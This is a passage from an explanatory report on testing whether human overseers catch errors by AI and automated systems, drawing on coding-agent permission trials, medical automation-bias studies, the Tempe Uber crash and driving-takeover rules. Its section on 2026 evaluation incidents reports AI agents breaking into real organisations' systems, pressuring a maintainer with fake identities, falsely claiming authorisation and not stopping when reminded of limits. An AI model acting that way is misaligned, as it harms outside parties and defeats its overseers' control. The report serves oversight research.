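β* = [P(good) / P(faulty)] × [(V<sub>acceptance</sub> + C<sub>false alarm</sub>) / (V<sub>hit</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)]

Here P is how common each kind of output is, V is the value of a right answer and C is the harm from a wrong one. The overseer should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a good one. If 1 output in 100 is faulty and all the values and harms are equal, β* is 99, so the overseer should object only when the evidence is very strong. If catching an error matters 99 times as much as letting a good output through, β* falls to 1.

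Rejecting a command delays the developer, but a deleted database may mostly hurt colleagues or customers. A threshold that is sensible for the developer may therefore be far too high for the company.

Inattention also contributes to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 60 people that compared searches in which 10 per cent and 50 per cent of cases had a target. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A ten-minute test may not reveal this cause because it gives people little time to get bored.

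The seeded errors can distort the result. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of the ordinary displays. In one part of the experiment they added extra displays and told the students after each one whether it had contained a T. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms. In one version all 50 extra displays contained a T, which raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10 to 25 per cent. Later experiments indicated that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly when their targets resembled the real ones.

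This is useful for training but a problem for measurement. A company that plants many dangerous deletions will make its developers watch for deletions, and its test will overstate how many they catch on a normal day. Feedback can bias a test in the other direction. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was no target. Overseers in a test should therefore get the same feedback as they do at work, which is often none.

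Testing overseers with realistically rare errors takes a lot of time. Planting 50 errors at a rate of 1 per cent requires 5,000 outputs, which would take one person 56 hours to read at 40 seconds each. One solution is to plant the errors gradually over nine months, as Evans and colleagues did. Another is to recruit many people and show each of them a single error.

### The Claude Code trial

Anthropic took the second approach with Claude Code. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. That rate alone shows little about whether users notice errors, because most commands deserve approval. To test how people respond to a command that should be rejected, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one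 permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The company ran the same commands past auto mode, an automated check that is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937, or 89 per cent.

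Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than auto mode alone. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that had passed the automated check, but the trial did not test this.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from the trial for either people or auto mode, so the comparison is incomplete. An automated check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. A rough estimate of the testers' sensitivity can use the 3 per cent of prompts that users reject in ordinary use as the false-alarm rate, assuming that all those rejections are false alarms. This gives a *d′* of about 0.8 and a *c* of about 1.5, meaning that people were poor at distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones and strongly inclined to approve.

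Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the figures to justify making auto mode the default, and it says in the same announcement that business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25 per cent more code changes. The developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic staff told him, some weeks before the company published the evidence, that the risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. The announcement doesn't name the vendor or the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. But the result also reflects badly on Anthropic, because permission prompts were its own safeguard.

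It is uncertain how far the 13.6 per cent applies to real developers. The testers had no stake in the code, and people may take more care with their own files. But the testers also knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. Many real users have also switched the prompts off, so they can't catch a bad command at the approval stage. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

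Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. An AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This result agrees with the trial but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A business that follows this advice should not assume its reviewers will do much better than the testers unless it has changed the review conditions.

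### Heart sounds and the "decide first" remedy

The Claude Code trial tested single errors in a system that otherwise behaved normally. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the whole system deteriorates. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system.

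The physicians read beforehand that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. In fact the researchers had written its recommendations so that 90 per cent were correct in the first block of ten sounds, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

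Half the physicians saw the recommendation first. The other half listened and gave their own classification before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Researchers often propose this second procedure as a remedy for automation bias, and Schlicker and colleagues expected the group using it to override more of the wrong recommendations.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58 per cent is also the share of wrong recommendations that the physicians did not follow. There were only two possible answers, so someone tossing a coin would have disagreed with the system half the time, and 58 per cent is less of an improvement on 13.6 per cent than it appears.

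Deciding first did not help. In the last block, the physicians who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. The initial answers of those who decided first were still about as accurate as before, so they must have abandoned correct answers in favour of wrong recommendations. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it does not support claiming credit for it.

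Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on the physicians' ratings. As the system got worse, the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the system. When they disagreed with the system, they seem to have taken it as a sign that they were wrong, perhaps because of the 96 per cent figure.

Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned the system's declining reliability when asked an open question afterwards, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Many had overridden individual recommendations without concluding that the system was faulty. An oversight claim should therefore specify whether people must catch single errors or recognise a general malfunction. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to recognise a general malfunction because they can monitor results across many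 patients.

In the first block, the system was right 90 per cent of the time, so physicians who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90 per cent. The physicians in the study scored 81 per cent because of false alarms: they overrode more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. People and AI together should outperform the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than people alone. The physicians failed the first standard when the system was good and the second when it was bad.

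### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The mammography experiments measure how much a wrong suggestion changes an expert's judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly benign to highly suspicious. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

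| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since a neighbouring category may lead to the same treatment. The suggestions were also invented, and almost a third of the later ones were wrong, a high error rate for a product a hospital would buy. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the comparison strong within the study but warns against applying the figures to clinical practice.

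A lower AI error rate would not necessarily make people safer, because overseers may miss a larger share of the remaining errors. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images in which a simulated AI drew boxes around supposed targets. As the boxes became more accurate, overall performance improved, but people also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong object. A safety case that relies on a detection rate measured with an early, unreliable version of a system may therefore overestimate how often people will notice errors in a more accurate successor.

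Another mammography experiment tested the more dangerous kind of error, in which the AI marks a cancer as clear. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. So part of the problem arose before readers judged the evidence, because some never looked properly at the cancer.

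### Biased recommendations

Bias in hiring or lending is harder to seed because a single output rarely reveals it. A recruiter who sees one qualified woman with a low score cannot know that the software has lowered women's scores in general. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory can still apply, provided testers first choose a standard of fairness.

With a standard in place, a company could take 200 past applications that experts have judged, lower the software's scores for half of the qualified women, and give the files to its recruiters. It could then compare how often the recruiters select these women and equally qualified women whose scores were unchanged. If the rates are the same, the recruiters have corrected the bias, whether or not they noticed it. If the women with lowered scores lose most of their places, the review has done little to protect them. The company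 could repeat the test with selection rates by sex shown on the screen, which would give recruiters a cue that individual files lack.

Experiments give reason to expect that some bias would get past human overseers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which people saw a model's score while making decisions. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions because people anchored on the number. An employer or lender that counts on staff to correct an unfair score should check that the staff don't adopt it.

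A simple warning can help in some settings. In a series of experiments, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* gave people without medical training biased AI advice in a simulated medical task. Those warned that the AI could be wrong adopted less of its bias. Whether the AI's errors were false positives or false negatives made no detectable difference to how far people followed it. Doctors with real patients might respond differently, and might soon ignore a warning they see every day.

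### When people did catch errors

Some overseers resisted wrong outputs well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel), once with AI and once without. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This is encouraging, but each experience group contributed only 30 such readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did much worse. The false marks also gave readers a particular spot to check, which they would not have if the AI missed an aneurysm.

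Having people make their own assessment before they see the computer's output has worked with mammograms, although it failed with heart sounds. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared people who saw computer marks together with a mammogram and people who searched the mammogram before the marks appeared. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. Differences between the tasks may explain why the results differed. After a search, computer marks can add places to look, and the person can check each one. A verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" on a faint heart sound gives the person nothing new to check, so someone who disagrees has only their confidence to rely on. An organisation can't assume that the method will work for its own task.

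The way an organisation presents a system can also affect whether overseers notice its errors. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports better detection when readers learn that the computer aid makes mistakes. In the experiment with boxes around targets, people who recognised that the simulated AI was performing badly searched more thoroughly and found more of the targets it had missed. The physicians in the heart-sound trial, by contrast, had read only a high accuracy figure. A fair introduction would include examples of the system's errors, and the test should use the same introduction as the workplace.

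People may also engage more with decisions that are fewer and larger. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Many of those rejected plans presumably reflect a preference for a different approach, so the 39 per cent figure does not measure how often users notice errors. But the difference shows that users of the same product can respond either thoughtfully or automatically, depending on what they are asked to approve.

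### Conditions a test must meet

A detection rate supports an oversight claim only to the extent that the test resembled the work. Four of the studies compare as follows:

| | Overseers | Workload | Error frequency | Warning | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: dangerous commands | Paid testers | Coding tasks in a test environment | One per session | Knew of an evaluation, not its subject | Altered text in one prompt |
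| Schlicker and colleagues: heart sounds | Physicians and final-year students | 40 sounds, no other duties | 10 to 100% of recommendations | None about the decline | Edited recommendations, later with mismatched displays |
| Evans and colleagues: planted cancers | Radiologists in their own clinic | Normal | About 1% of cases | Had agreed to a study, but recognised no planted case | Real mammograms, no AI error |
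| Dratsch and colleagues: mammogram suggestions | Radiologists of varying experience | 50 mammograms | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | None, believed the AI was real | Invented suggestions |

The test should use the people who will do the job, including the newest. Very experienced radiologists caught so many more errors than inexperienced ones that testing only senior volunteers could double the apparent detection rate.

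The test should give overseers their usual number of cases, deadlines and interruptions, and last as long as a real shift. If the Claude Code trial had stopped after the first few prompts, it would have measured a rate of about 17 per cent and missed the later decline to 5 per cent.

Test errors should appear about as often as real ones. If that is too rare for a practical test, the organisation can spread the test errors over many people or several months. If it has to use a higher rate, it should treat the result as a best case.

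Overseers should not know when an error is coming or what kind it will be. The organisation need not deceive them about the test itself. They can agree in advance that planted errors may appear in the coming months, and the organisation can tell them afterwards which cases it planted.

A realistic test reproduces the cause of an error along with its side effects. Boeing moved the stabiliser in its simulator but left out the alerts that a faulty sensor would also have set off. Testers take a similar shortcut if they only replace the text of one command proposed by a coding agent. An agent that has misread a configuration file might first propose several odd commands, produce error messages and then explain confidently why a deletion will fix them. The earlier oddities could alert the developer, or the explanation could persuade them, so the shortcut may underestimate or overestimate how often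 developers notice errors. Testers can avoid it by introducing the fault earlier, for example by giving the agent a wrong configuration file in an isolated copy of the project, and letting it produce the harmful command itself.

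## Measuring whether overseers act correctly and in time

A developer who spots a dangerous command can still lose the database by stopping the wrong process or by stopping the right one too late. That developer counts as a success in the detection rate but not in the catch rate. To measure the catch rate, testers have to continue the exercise after the overseer notices the error, until it is clear whether the response would have prevented the harm.

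### The stages of a response

Suppose the company with the coding agent switches off its approval prompts, so that the agent acts first and a developer only watches. The agent then schedules a customer database for deletion in ten minutes. The developer's response might go like this (the times are invented):

| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cue appears | A warning reaches the developer's screen | 2 |
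| Notice | The developer, working in another window, sees it | 3 |
| Diagnose | The developer works out which database it is and whether anyone wants it deleted | 3 |
| Decide | The developer asks the database's owner whether to cancel | 2 |
| Act | The developer finds and enters the cancel command | 0.5 |
| Take effect | The system cancels the deletion | 0.5 |

The total is 11 minutes, so the database is lost, although no single stage looks careless. If the developer had the authority to cancel without asking, the response would take nine minutes and succeed. Timing has to start when the agent makes the error, because a tester who started the clock at the warning would record only nine of the 11 minutes and wrongly conclude that the developer had a minute to spare.

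The stages overlap, and people go back to an earlier one when their first diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Testers should therefore time the whole response instead of adding up stages they measured separately. Recording where each response failed still helps, because different failures need different remedies. If developers notice 80 of 100 planted deletions, choose the right action for 68 and complete it in time for 51, the catch rate is 51 per cent. The company loses 20 databases because nobody noticed the deletion, 12 because developers chose the wrong action and 17 because they finished too late.

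### Why slow responses matter more than the average

Suppose the company tries two warning screens, with ten developers on each. With screen A, every developer cancels the deletion eight minutes after the agent schedules it. With screen B, eight developers cancel it after five minutes and two after 15. Screen B has the better average, at seven minutes, but two of its ten developers lose the database, while none of those using screen A do.

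Averages become even more misleading when some people never respond, because they have no response time to include. If the two slow developers had missed the warning, the average for screen B would fall to five minutes, even though the same two databases would be lost. Tests should report the share of all planted errors that people stopped before the deadline, together with the slowest times. A single assumed value, such as the four seconds in FAA guidance for a runaway stabiliser, does not show how many people will take longer.

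### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a detailed timeline:

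| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle, and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
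| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the SUV's path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

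Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second suppression because false alarms could have caused violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the software applied no emergency braking to reduce the impact.

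Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

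These choices left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34 per cent of her driving time looking down towards it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A response that fast might just have been enough if an alert had sounded when the software first detected the pedestrian, since full braking within 3.5 seconds of detection would have stopped the SUV in time. But the software did not yet predict a collision, and alerting the operator to every such object would have caused constant false alarms. In Volvo's simulation, Volvo's system warned the operator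 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for a three-second response. Preventing this crash therefore required automatic braking or an operator who was already watching.

Uber had reason to doubt that operators would keep watching the road. In the year before the crash it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, but it rarely checked the cameras that faced them. About five months before the crash it went from two people per vehicle to one, which allowed it to run more test vehicles. Its training included a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians. That kind of exercise can show that an alert person brakes in time, but not that the same person will be watching the road during a long, uneventful drive on a familiar route.

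### What driver studies found

Researchers have measured many drivers taking back control from automated cars, often in simulators. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. For 520 further cases, the review gives an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. No single takeover time fits all conditions, because drivers usually respond faster in urgent situations and other tasks slow them down, especially mentally demanding ones.

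Taking the controls is also only part of the response. In the simulator experiment reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, and nobody took longer than 5.55 seconds. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control, and the slowest needed 21.2 seconds. Timing only the button press would have missed nearly all of the long delays.

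The fastest response is not necessarily the safest. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that one group of researchers found drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another group found that drivers understood the traffic around them best with 16 to 30 seconds. An oversight test that rewards speed alone could favour people who act before they understand the problem.

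Some cars give far less warning than any of these studies recommend. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles that issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane, which is too late to help most drivers.

Other cars give no warning when the driver needs to step in. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers of partly automated cars often intervene on their own initiative, so researchers have no takeover request from which to measure response time. People overseeing AI face the same situation when a system makes an error without any sign of trouble. Response times measured from an alert are weak evidence of how long people take without one.

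### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval requirements for cars that steer and control their speed within a motorway lane for long periods. It has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. The car must issue a "transition demand" when the driver has to take over. It must keep driving in the meantime and make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

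Under the regulation, the car stops if the driver does not respond within ten seconds, so there is no assumption that every driver will. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point even if nobody takes over.

The UN rules require the car to respond to an imminent collision by braking, as hard as it can if necessary, or steering away. In Tempe, Uber's software instead left this most urgent part of the task to the operator. The rules also limit the cars to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing lanes, which are easier to drive on than a city street at night.

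The car must also monitor whether the driver is available. It has to detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and issues a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. A driver absorbed in a film could pass this check. That is acceptable only because the car does not rely on the driver to spot hazards, so an AI developer could not use the same check for an overseer who has to notice errors unprompted.

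Ten seconds may still be too short for some drivers to regain full control, as the 21-second case suggests. A driver can end the demand by taking the steering wheel, if the car confirms they are attentive, but may then need longer to drive steadily. The regulation may also come to apply to fewer cars, because GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) contains a proposal to exempt vehicles whose lane-keeping system is approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

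### AI agents that ran for hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations.

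In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and rejected it. The project's approval step helped by giving the maintainer time to decide, because the code could not enter the project without approval. But the maintainer was an outsider AISI had never assigned to oversee its agents, so AISI could not have claimed oversight credit for the refusal in advance. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

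AISI's own staff were slow to notice an agent's unsanctioned activity but quick to stop it. The activity began on July 25, and general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. Practising the shutdown could have saved minutes at most, whereas monitoring the exercise as it ran could have saved up to three days, and AISI is now introducing such monitoring.

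Anthropic took months to notice similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21. It found all three cases on July 24, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

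In September, Anthropic (2026) published a fuller assessment that included a fourth incident, from January. Staff had found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic does not describe a person stopping any of the runs. One timed out, one used up its budget and one ended after the model lost access to its target. In another, the model realised its target was real and stopped by itself.

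The fastest outside intervention came from an automated security system at a public software registry, which removed a malicious package after about an hour. By then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies examining new packages, but one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real database. An hour was too slow to prevent this, although it would be a respectable time for a human investigation.

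These incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the models ran without their usual safeguards. They also don't measure how well a person watching live would have done. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. An oversight claim based on such reviews would have to include the hours or months before the review in the response time.

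The September assessment also shows how an overseer who notices a problem and asks the agent about it could misdiagnose it by accepting the first answer. Researchers inserted questions into the record of one attack to see how the model would have answered. When asked whether it had authorisation, Claude Opus 4.7 said yes 75 per cent of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that it did not.

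An instruction to stop may also lose its effect. In another experiment, researchers reminded Claude Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Testers should therefore check whether the agent is still inactive some time after the overseer intervenes. A control that cuts off the agent's access is a safer basis for credit than a message asking it to comply, but it needs testing too. In the January incident, the model tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration.

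### What stops people who have noticed

Some overseers notice a problem in time to deal with it but do nothing, and unclear authority is one reason. The developer in the database example lost two minutes asking permission, and would have lost more if the owner had been asleep. AISI's staff, by contrast, could end all the runs and disable internal access to the most capable models on the same morning. An organisation can avoid the delay by naming in advance who may pause a system without asking, including a system that belongs to another team. It should then test the arrangement with the owner unavailable.

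False alarms also discourage people from acting. Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments (the tasks its models learn on) as false positives, so some of these environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers had a cue and more than seconds to respond, but they judged it wrongly. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. It could test whether that works by planting environments with known faults among the flagged ones and counting how many the reviewers dismiss.

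Pressure to keep work moving makes it more tempting for reviewers to dismiss warnings. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each flagged case. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month, and its checks flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. A general freeze spares reviewers from having to hold up a particular colleague's work. But it also delays every change, so a company can't rely on it to catch errors routinely.

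Intervening can itself do harm. In an earlier incident described by the NTSB, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. That was probably better than a head-on collision, but it shows that an overseer may have to choose between two kinds of damage. UN Regulation 157 deals with this by making the car slow down moderately, turn on its hazard lights and look for the safest available place to stop. An AI agent that is halfway through transferring hospital records may likewise need to finish or reverse the transfer, because an immediate halt could leave doctors with incomplete files. A realistic test should include some cases in which pressing the stop button at once is the wrong action.

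Letting software stop the system first and ask a person afterwards can reduce these barriers. The classifier that Anthropic introduced after the July incidents blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a human, so the person no longer has to act faster than the agent. But someone still has to decide whether to restart the task, and may approve the restart too readily if most alerts are false. The company would need to measure how often people restart tasks that should stay stopped.

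### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person in such a system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. After an accident, the nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame, even with little control over what the system did, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish argues that in cases such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were struggling to understand.

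The Tempe crash fits this argument only in part. The operator had working brakes and a clear view, but she was watching a show when her job was to watch the road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It noted that people are generally very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had chosen to disable Volvo's braking system, withhold the alert and remove the second operator. An operator with no phone could still have been daydreaming, and would have received the same 0.2 seconds of warning.

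Holding overseers responsible may discourage them from using their phones, but it can't give them more time or a clearer cue. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds, and stopped suppressing emergency braking. Investigators could identify these remedies because they had recordings of both the software and the operator. An organisation that uses AI agents needs similar records of when each cue appeared, when someone opened it, what they did and when the agent stopped.

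## Working out how much credit the evidence supports

A test of overseers produces counts, such as how many planted errors they noticed and how many they stopped in time. An organisation that wants oversight credit has to turn these counts into an estimate of how much harm its overseers will prevent. The arithmetic is simple, but the result often supports less credit than one would expect from the counts.

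### Calculating the catch rate

Overseers catch an error only if four things happen in turn, so the catch rate is the product of four chances:

> **Catch rate** = chance that a cue appears × chance that the overseer notices it × chance of the right action × chance that the action is in time

Each chance after the first is conditional on the step before, so it covers only the cases that passed that step. In the earlier example, developers noticed 80 of 100 planted deletions, chose the right action for 68 and completed it in time for 51. If a warning appeared every time, the chances are 100 per cent, 80 per cent, 85 per cent (68 of 80) and 75 per cent (51 of 68), and their product is 51 per cent. Multiplying 80, 68 and 51 per cent instead would count the early failures more than once and give 28 per cent.

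Good results at each step can still give a mediocre catch rate. If the cue always appears and each of the other three steps succeeds nine times in ten, the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. For a catch rate of 99 per cent, each of the three would have to succeed about 997 times in 1,000.

A company should also be careful about combining results from different tests. If it tests whether people notice subtle errors but measures how quickly they respond to obvious ones, the combined result doesn't describe either kind of error. Similarly, a drill in which everyone knows that something is wrong is weak evidence of how people act when they are only half sure.

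The first chance, that a dangerous command is shown to the developer at all, is easy to overlook. A coding agent that asks for approval may not ask about every command. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules cover practically any command. If half of all dangerous commands run without a prompt, a developer who recognizes every dangerous command shown can still catch at most half of them.

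### From catch rate to uncaught errors

The harm that remains depends on how often errors occur as well as on how many people catch:

> **Uncaught errors** = number of errors × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a company has 200 developers, each of whom gets 300 commands a day to approve, or 60,000 in all. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous (an invented rate), the agents propose six dangerous commands a day.

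| Catch rate | Uncaught dangerous commands | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (assumed) | One about every 17 days | 100 |
| 95% | One about every 3 days | 20 |
| 90% | One about every 2 days | 10 |
| 13.6% (the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code trial) | About five a day | 1.2 |

A safety case that assumed a catch rate of 99 per cent when the true rate was 13.6 per cent would understate the number of uncaught commands by a factor of 86. The rate in practice could be even lower, because the testers' refusal rate fell to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts, and developers who answer 300 prompts a day would give most of their answers after that point.

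A company can also start from the harm it can accept and work out the catch rate it needs. Six dangerous commands a day make about 2,200 a year if the agents run every day. A company that can tolerate two data losses a year therefore needs a catch rate of 99.9 per cent, which people reading commands on a screen cannot achieve.

The company would do better to reduce the number of dangerous commands that depend on a person. If technical limits stopped 99 in 100 of them, about 22 a year would reach the developers, who would need to catch 91 per cent of those. The company would still have to prove that the limits work, but it can test software against thousands of commands overnight. It would also have to retest the developers on the commands that get past the limits, since those may be harder to recognise.

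### How many planted errors a claim needs

Overseers can do well in a short test by luck. If their true catch rate is 90 per cent, they have a 35 per cent chance of catching all ten planted errors in a test. Testers guard against this by planting enough errors that overseers who fall short of the claimed catch rate would rarely pass.

The usual standard is 95 per cent confidence. It means that overseers whose true catch rate is no better than the claimed minimum would pass at most one time in 20. If the minimum is *c* and the test allows no misses, the number of errors *n* must satisfy *c*<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives:

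*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(*c*)

For *c* = 0.99 the answer is 299. A test that allows one miss needs more errors:

| Claimed catch rate | Planted errors needed with no miss | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The testers should choose a column before they start. If they plan a test with 299 errors but extend it to 473 after seeing one miss, the overseers get two chances to pass, and the risk of approving a group that catches only 99 per cent of errors rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

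Good overseers will also often fail a test that allows no misses. A group that catches 99.5 per cent of errors has only a 22 per cent chance of catching all 299, and a group that catches 99.9 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the overseers are worse than claimed, but it leaves the company without evidence for the claim. To get the credit, the company has to run a larger test that allows some misses.

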